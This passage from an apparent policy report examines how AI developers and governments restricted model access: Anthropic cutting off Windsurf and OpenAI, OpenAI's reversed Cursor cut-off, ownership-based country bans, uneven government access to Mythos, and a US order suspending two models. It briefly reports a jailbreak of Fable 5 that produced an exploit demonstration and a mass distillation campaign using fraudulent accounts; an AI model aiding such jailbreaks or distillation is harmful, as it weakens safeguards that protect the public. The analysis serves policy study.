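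METR's review was independent, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting it and letting METR publish unwelcome conclusions. But METR studied how fast Anthropic was progressing and did not decide whether the limit on customers was justified. It also couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

Anthropic's researchers can use a new model for capability work after 14 days, but the limit on customers has no end date.

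## Cutting off rivals: Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor

Fable 5's limit on AI development applies to every customer, but developers have also refused to supply particular companies because of what those companies make or who owns them. In 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf and then OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, another coding tool. Safety played only a small part in the reasons the developers gave, so the cases help show how a developer treats rivals when protecting the public isn't its main stated reason.

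### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf makes a code editor in which programmers can ask an AI model to write or change code. It buys access to models from several developers and competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In spring 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

In early June, Anthropic cut almost all of Windsurf's capacity for Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic had already left Windsurf out of the Claude 4 launch, although competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access that day.

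Windsurf said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* that it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It stopped offering Claude 3.x directly to free and trial users, who could still use the models in Windsurf if they bought access from Anthropic and entered their own API key.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also mentioned limited computing capacity. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to cut some customer's capacity, but not why it chose Windsurf. Requests made with a user's own API key also take about the same computing power, though fewer people will bother to set one up.

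OpenAI did not own Windsurf at the time, and Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone publicly knew. OpenAI's bid then failed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, as *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes. Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company in July and announced then that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

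This is close to a controlled comparison. Windsurf had much the same product and users as in June, but OpenAI was no longer about to own it. Cognition also competes with Claude Code, so competing in coding tools evidently wasn't enough for a company to lose access. Anthropic objected to supplying a company that builds competing models.

### OpenAI, July 2025

On 29 July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, which relays a report by Wired. The press accounts mention no notice period. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5 and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". GPT-5 came out nine days after Anthropic revoked the access.

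Those terms, as The American Bazaar quotes them, forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate" the service. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

The two companies may have been talking about different activities. Anthropic complained about programmers using a coding tool, while OpenAI defended the common practice of testing a competitor's model against one's own. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. OpenAI may have been doing both, but outsiders can't see the usage records that would show this.

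Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so OpenAI stood to lose little if it had only been comparing models. Four weeks later, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. But they had agreed to those tests in early summer, so the publication doesn't show how well the exception worked after the cut-off.

Bans on building competing models are common. OpenAI has one, and says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has similar terms. Anthropic's ban covers any competing product or service, whereas a ban aimed only at copying would just forbid customers to train models on the outputs. Read literally, Anthropic's ban could cover Cursor, Copilot and Devin, which all run on Claude and compete with Claude Code. Anthropic presumably allows these products because the companies behind them are good customers. Customers can therefore tell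 little from the published terms about whether Anthropic will cut them off.

### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor.

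OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, proposed 12 November as the last day of Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Cursor would keep existing models until then but would not get new ones, including Astra.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also wrote that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra, which OpenAI was about to rate Critical for hacking.

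The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. Even if OpenAI was only unsure about SpaceX, it would have had to give notice in that period or lose the right to cancel. It may therefore have made the August announcement partly to avoid losing that right.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who now works for SpaceX, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (tbreak). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at only about 5%, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor's chat with their own API keys, but not in features such as autocomplete. OpenAI also recommended its Codex extension, which works inside Cursor. The analyst firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI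 had turned access to its models into a competitive tool.

The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections around its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made it possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

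OpenAI has not explained how the protections work. In August it complained about what Musk's companies had done, and that record had not changed by December. The new protections may work even if OpenAI doesn't trust SpaceX, for example by making it hard to collect outputs in bulk. In that case a less exclusive remedy was available, much like the quality condition that Hilti could have put on other makers' nails. OpenAI may have needed the threat of a cut-off to get SpaceX to agree to the protections.

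OpenAI may also have changed its mind because of the commercial terms, which neither company disclosed, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic relays two unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch: that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

### Would a customer that wasn't a rival have kept its access?

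The developers' stated reasons were mostly commercial or contractual:

| Cut-off | Commercial reasons | Contractual reasons | Security reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic did not want to supply OpenAI and had limited capacity | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | None reported | OpenAI had broken the ban on building competing products | None reported |
| Cursor, August 2026 | None stated | Musk's companies had broken earlier agreements | OpenAI had to answer for the use of Astra |

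*AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes a rule that these decisions can be compared with. It would bar a developer from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality of service between "similarly situated users", including the developer's own products. How the rule applies would depend in large part on whether a customer owned by a rival still counts as similarly situated.

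Windsurf would probably have kept its access under such a rule. Anthropic could have allocated scarce capacity by price or past use, and Windsurf was willing to pay. Anthropic mentioned no misuse by Windsurf. Anthropic's better argument is a commercial one. It wanted to build on customers who would stay, and a company about to join OpenAI might not.

OpenAI lost access under a rule that only a competitor can break. A bank's programmers can use Claude Code to write banking software without breaking the rule, even though they do the same kind of work as OpenAI's programmers. A neutral rule could instead forbid all customers to train models on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic did not publish evidence that OpenAI had done that.

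OpenAI has the best case that it would have treated a non-rival the way it treated Cursor, because any supplier might drop a customer whose new owner had broken two earlier agreements. But the case is weaker because Twitter and xAI broke those agreements, while OpenAI had only praise for Cursor after working with it for almost four years.

Anthropic's treatment of Musk's companies suggests that rivalry isn't the only consideration. It barred xAI's developers from Claude in January 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Kaplan's reason for cutting off Windsurf would also have applied to Cursor once SpaceX owned it. Yet Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor and was adding capacity for it. By then Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month.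 That dependence gave it an obvious motive to stay on good terms with SpaceX, though it may have had other reasons to keep Cursor as a customer.

### Distillation as a reason

The risk of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers, is the strongest argument for refusing to supply a rival, because it connects the commercial reasons with safety. Distillation can cost far less than working out how to train the same skills from scratch. Worked solutions to hard problems are especially useful, as are long records of a model writing code, running it and correcting its mistakes. A coding tool is well placed to collect such records because it handles both the request and the answer and can record whether the programmer kept the result.

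In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, targeting its reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses and other request metadata.

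Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. They also can't tell from the number of exchanges how much the Chinese models improved. Musk's admission that xAI distilled OpenAI's models is stronger evidence that the practice happens, since he made it under oath and against his own interest. But it concerns xAI before SpaceX bought Cursor, and OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of distilling anything.

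The safety argument is that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, since a model trained on useful answers doesn't necessarily learn when to refuse. The commercial argument is that the rival gets some of the results of expensive research for the price of the API calls, and can then sell a competing model for less. Blocking the rival prevents both harms, so the block is poor evidence of which one the developer cared about.

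The developer's choice of whom to block is more informative. If it fears unsafe copies, it should worry most about companies that have weak safeguards or publish their weights. OpenAI had its own safeguards and already built models of similar ability, so whatever it learned from Claude probably added little danger. It was also one of the competitors that could take the most business from Anthropic. Safety is therefore a weak reason to cut off OpenAI, and a stronger reason to cut off a company that would publish a copy for anyone to alter.

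The ban's scope also matters. Fear of copying can justify a rule against saving outputs for training, limits on bulk requests, or an audit of what a customer keeps, but not stopping a rival's programmer from using Claude Code to fix a bug. Other concerns might justify that, such as the worry about speeding up AI development that Anthropic later cited for limiting Fable 5, but Anthropic is not reported to have raised them when it cut off OpenAI.

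### Refusal to deal in competition law

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court said so in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), but made an exception for a company that means to create or maintain a monopoly. The exception is narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because it had given up sales without a good business reason. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen* as at or near the outer limit of liability and warned that forcing companies to share can discourage investment.

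Windsurf's situation partly resembled Aspen, since Anthropic ended a paying relationship that both sides had found useful. But Windsurf would first have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was likely to gain it. That would have been difficult because Windsurf could offer its users Google's Gemini at a discount the same week. Mylan was in a stronger position against Celgene because no other drug could replace Thalomid in its tests. Anthropic could also have cited its shortage of capacity as a business reason for cutting Windsurf off.

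In the European Union, a dominant company has a special responsibility not to abuse its position. The Court of Justice set a demanding test in *Bronner* (1998), a dispute over a newspaper delivery network. In broad terms, a refusal is abusive only if:

1. it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asks for access,
2. that company can't do business without access, because no real or potential substitute exists, and
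3. the dominant company has no objective justification.

The Court relaxed this requirement in February 2025 in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make it work with an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel. The Court held that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company built its platform for others to use. The company can still refuse access that is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. If the only obstacle is a missing software template, the company may have to develop one within a reasonable time and can charge for it.

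An AI developer's API is also a product built for other companies to use, so a customer might rely on this ruling. The argument would be new, because Enel wanted its app to work with Android Auto, not to build a rival to it. The customer would also have to prove that the developer was dominant. The ruling is still useful on security, because a company that cites a danger to justify refusing access has to be able to show that the danger exists.

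Recent inquiries have dealt with AI access but not with this kind of refusal. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff warned that deals such as Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic could make it harder for other AI companies to get computing capacity and skilled staff, and for developers to change cloud provider. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was unlawfully keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp, a case about access to customers. No competition authority is publicly known to have opened a case about the Windsurf, OpenAI or Cursor decisions.

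### How the cut-offs fare on the five features

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the terms customers must follow, but not when they will cut off a competitor. Windsurf learned that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's ownership only after it had lost capacity. Cursor at least had a change-of-ownership clause in its contract, and OpenAI explained its decision on the day it gave notice.

Proportionality is hard to judge in Windsurf's case because Anthropic did not claim there was any danger. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it made an exception for safety testing, which narrowed the restriction and preserved the access outsiders most need to check a model. With Cursor, OpenAI withheld its newest and riskiest models first, which fits its concern about Astra. It would still have let individual developers use their own keys, which limits the harm to them. However, the answers would have appeared in software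 that SpaceX owned.

No independent party reviewed any of the decisions beforehand. A customer can sue for breach of contract, but that doesn't help if the contract allows the supplier to withdraw. An outside reviewer could have compared Anthropic's usage records with OpenAI's account of its benchmarking, or checked whether OpenAI's concerns about SpaceX applied to Cursor.

Anthropic did not treat companies equally in either decision, since each was against a competitor or a company it expected a competitor to own. A developer is usually free to do this, and openly refusing access for commercial reasons is more honest than making a false safety claim. But when the same developer later restricts a rival on safety grounds, outsiders have reason to ask for evidence of the danger.

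Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set a date for reconsidering the cut-offs. Windsurf regained access after OpenAI's bid failed, and Cursor kept access after SpaceX accepted new terms.

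## Exclusion by country and unequal access for governments

Anthropic cut off Windsurf in June 2025 because it expected OpenAI to own the company. Three months later, it made foreign ownership a general ground for refusing customers. In 2026, nationality also affected governments' access to the Mythos models. Britain tested Mythos Preview before its launch, while the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait until September.

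### The ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as RTÉ reported. Some Chinese groups got around this through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic tried to close that route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which barred organisations whose ownership structures "subject them to control from jurisdictions where our products are not permitted", wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. The wording on control is broader than the 50% threshold, so Anthropic could presumably also refuse a subsidiary whose Chinese parent controls it with 40% of the shares.

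The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which cites the Financial Times. It also mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore through which buyers get American technology.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff want. A subsidiary could distil Claude or use it to build tools for the Chinese military. Anthropic also worried that such companies would "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic is one of those trusted companies, so it openly gave a competitive reason alongside the security ones. The rule also serves its business, even if the security reasons are sincere.

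Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China. Google sells access to Gemini only in listed regions, which have not included mainland China. Both limits depend on the customer's location. An expert quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

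### Why a company might choose a crude test

Ownership is a poor measure of what a customer will do. A game studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access even if it only wants help translating menus, while a spy agency keeps access if it sets up a front company with a harmless-looking owner. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese developers suggest that a determined company could gain access despite the restriction.

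Legal compulsion is still a serious reason to look at ownership. An honest manager in Singapore can promise to keep Claude's answers from the Chinese government, but may have to break that promise if the parent company receives an order. Neither a contract nor a check of the manager's character solves this.

But other governments can also give orders to companies. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend two models for all foreign nationals, so a customer in Delhi also depends on what a foreign government may demand. Anthropic's rule therefore also rests on a political judgment, which many people share, that the United States and its allies will use such powers better than China will. Anthropic expresses this judgment when it writes that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests".

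Ownership is also fairly easy to check, since company registers list many owners and American sanctions rules already use a 50% ownership threshold. The alternatives are weaker. Anthropic can monitor a customer's requests, but it can't see how the answers are used. It could inspect a subsidiary's security, but it would learn little about any order the subsidiary might receive the following year.

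A less exclusive remedy would let a subsidiary apply for an exemption if it could show that its parent had no access to its data or staff. Anthropic could also bar these companies only from its strongest models, but the announcement includes neither option.

### Which governments got Mythos, and when

Governments did not get the Mythos models at the same time:

| Government | Access in 2026 |
|---|---|
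| United States | Government bodies tested Mythos Preview before its launch, and the NSA used it by late April |
| United Kingdom | AISI tested Mythos Preview before its launch but did not get Mythos 5.1 in September |
| Germany | The cybersecurity agency BSI had talks with Anthropic in April but no direct access |
| Japan | The government and several banks got access in early June |
| European Union | The cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get Mythos 5.1 |
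| India | Talks continued in July, and the cybersecurity agency CERT-In had access by November |

The Indian dates are the least certain. In June, Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reported that several Indian agencies already had access. But IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that on 13 July India's IT Secretary, S. Krishnan, said talks with Anthropic and the US authorities were still under way and American export restrictions were a hurdle. Krishnan's statement is better evidence because the June report relied on an unnamed source.

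Anthropic published no criteria for giving governments access, so there are none to explain these differences. The closest thing to a criterion is a statement by Japan's cybersecurity minister that Anthropic had extended access to like-minded countries, reported in Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*.

Security arrangements probably explain part of the EU's wait. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides still had to settle the terms. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they had yet to agree on how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while the model was in use. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggests that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and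 as little risk of leaks as possible. He describes AISI as proven and the EU's AI Office as "an unknown quantity".

AISI's later experience counts against this explanation. In September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic gave AISI no reason, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI had handled the first Mythos model without any known problem, and no public evidence suggests it had since become less secure.

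**Legal status** may have mattered too. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and can't order a developer to do anything. The AI Office enforces the AI Act, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission said in May it would "ensure" access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers started in August. Anthropic eventually gave access to ENISA, which doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules for models. This fits RUSI's account, but ENISA would also be the obvious user for a tool that finds software flaws.

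The EU got a similar tool from another company despite having a regulator. In May, OpenAI agreed to give European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Tech Brew's *GPT for thee, Mythos for me* reported. Anthropic could presumably have made a comparable offer then, unless the US government prevented it. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos at the time, and the June order complicated the talks with ENISA, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

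Politics explains the Japanese and British cases best. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her government in mid-May that it would get access within two weeks (The Straits Times, *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI*). She confirmed the access on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). A Treasury secretary would be unlikely to give a date for a private company's decision if his government had no part in it, though Anthropic may have chosen Japan by itself and only told the Treasury.

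In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation: "because they're American companies".

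The security reason would make sense for a release to hundreds of companies, any of which might leak or misuse the model. It is weaker for one government laboratory whose job is to find dangers before release. Delaying its access also carries a safety risk, because British testers might notice something the Americans missed.

Britain got its access back within weeks. On 12 October, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had worked with Washington to keep early access for AISI, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan didn't list every model, so it is unclear whether AISI also got Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit. Nobody reported that AISI had to improve its security first. Narayan warned that a country that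 relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American government's use of Mythos makes its role as gatekeeper harder to defend. On 4 June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations and had placed engineers inside the agency, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The report relied at least partly on an unnamed source. If the report is right, the American government delayed its allies' use of Mythos for defense and also used it for attacks. Such attacks may protect the public, but the arrangement gives one state an advantage that others can't check.

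### What other countries did

Several governments tried to become less dependent on American models. RUSI lists a European package for technological sovereignty and a British coalition that includes the arms maker BAE Systems and plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The French developer Mistral was discussing a security model with European banks, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so not all such projects are reactions to Mythos.

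India asked Washington for assurances against abrupt cut-offs in AI access, the news agency ANI reported in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). While the Indian agency CERT-In waited for Mythos, it tested software with other models that offered an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capability. When it got Mythos, it gave the model only small data sets because it did not want to expose government secrets to a model on foreign servers.

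Chinese models with published weights are the easiest substitute, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already has. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a May 2026 ranking from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, that gave Chinese companies a share of more than 35%. The ranking leaves out people who go directly to a developer, so it is only a rough guide.

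China may also limit this supply. In July, Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese systems.

On 16 October, China proposed to add 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that an exporter would need a licence for a model's weights and core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

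- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations. No released Chinese model had reached this, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights. Four Chinese models had, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The draft doesn't name the rankings that count.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a narrower rule covering only models trained on data China considers important. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through an app or API, and that technology that is already public would stay free. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source work. The draft therefore threatens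 future downloads of the largest models more than present use, and gives developers a reason to publish early.

Companies already have to register such exports, but the list was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

The ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and stop malicious groups from attacking critical systems, according to the state-run Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Those aims are a good reason for the proposed ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code and evades detection, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes. They are a weaker reason to license every very large model, and ChinaTalk argues that the controls on frontier models mainly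 protect intellectual property. An opinion article in Business Standard argues instead that China may have real security fears, because it is willing to give up some of the economic power it has gained from cheap models.

### What equal treatment could mean for states

Equal treatment would be a bad rule for a dangerous tool if it meant giving every government the same model on the same day, because only some governments attack hospitals and banks abroad. North Korea's exclusion is therefore not evidence of favouritism.

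A more reasonable demand is one rule for every government, even if the results are unequal. For example, an agency might get access if it uses the model only to find and repair flaws, reports those flaws to the software's makers, protects the model against theft, and lets an inspector check all this. ENISA could try to meet these conditions and would know what to fix if it failed. A state that uses the model for attacks would fail, and so would the NSA if the Financial Times report is correct. Anthropic could still decide to support American attacks, but it would have to defend that as taking sides, not as a safety measure.

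A rule that looks neutral can also treat countries unequally. China says its proposed export controls are routine and "not directed at any specific country", according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But officials would decide many licences case by case, so they could approve a sale to one country and refuse the same sale to another. In January 2025, China had itself accused the United States of creating hierarchies in AI and called for non-discriminatory treatment, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*.

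A useful test is whether the excluded party could qualify by changing its behaviour. An agency could do so by improving its security, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not, because it can't choose its parent company. Anthropic may be right that no behaviour protects a company against a legal order from Beijing. If so, the exclusion is still based on a risk, but it treats everyone in the group as equally dangerous.

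### How the country rules fare on the five features

Anthropic's ownership rule has the clearest published criterion, since most companies can work out which side of the 50% line they fall on. Governments had no similar published criterion for access to Mythos. China published its thresholds before they took effect and asked for comments, which is more notice than AISI got in September.

The ownership rule does badly on proportionality because it covers all of Anthropic's models, including the weakest. A barred company can download a capable Chinese model instead, so refusing it an older Claude model prevents little harm. Refusing it a Mythos-class model is easier to justify because that model has fewer substitutes.

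No independent body reviewed any of these decisions. Anthropic applies its own ownership rule, and China's ministries will judge the comments on their own draft. The White House wanted American officials to review models before British officials did, but those American officials work for the government that gains from reviewing them first.

None of the restrictions has an end date. China's limit of 2 trillion parameters covers only a few leading models today, but Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion, so the limit could come to cover ordinary models unless the ministry raises it. The American hold on British testing lasted only a few weeks, but it ended after lobbying, not on a date or condition the White House had announced.

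## The US order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. This took the models away from people who were already using them, whereas most of the governments that had waited for Mythos had never had it. Outsiders can partly check the danger behind the order by looking at whether other public models could do the same things. If they could, suspending these two prevented little harm.

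### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. It had told the government several times that Fable was coming and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude in its cloud, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

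The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The rule applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off Americans too, and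 both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

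### When access counts as an export

Governments use export controls to keep goods and knowledge with military uses from their adversaries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian products with such uses need an export licence. BIS normally publishes its rules, but it can also tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter like the one Lutnick used, that it needs a licence for particular exports.

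If an American firm explains a controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, US rules treat the explanation as an export to Canada, called a deemed export, because she can take what she has learned home. Applied to Fable 5, the rule covered Canadian programmers in San Francisco as well as Toronto, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company could also break the rule indirectly if its foreign employees used software that sent requests to the model.

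It is doubtful whether using a model through an API is an export, since the customer receives answers but not the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

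Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

A weak legal basis is poor evidence of a bad motive. A sincerely worried official with no law written for AI models might well use the closest existing one. The choice of law also explains why the order depended on nationality, which has little to do with a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign criminal can.

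### Could other models do the same?

An availability test measures marginal risk by checking whether other tools can do the same thing. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported these matches:

| What Fable 5 did | Models that did the same, according to Anthropic |
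|---|---|
| Found the flaws in the report | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrated how to exploit one of them | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, an attacker gained nothing by getting Fable 5 to do it.

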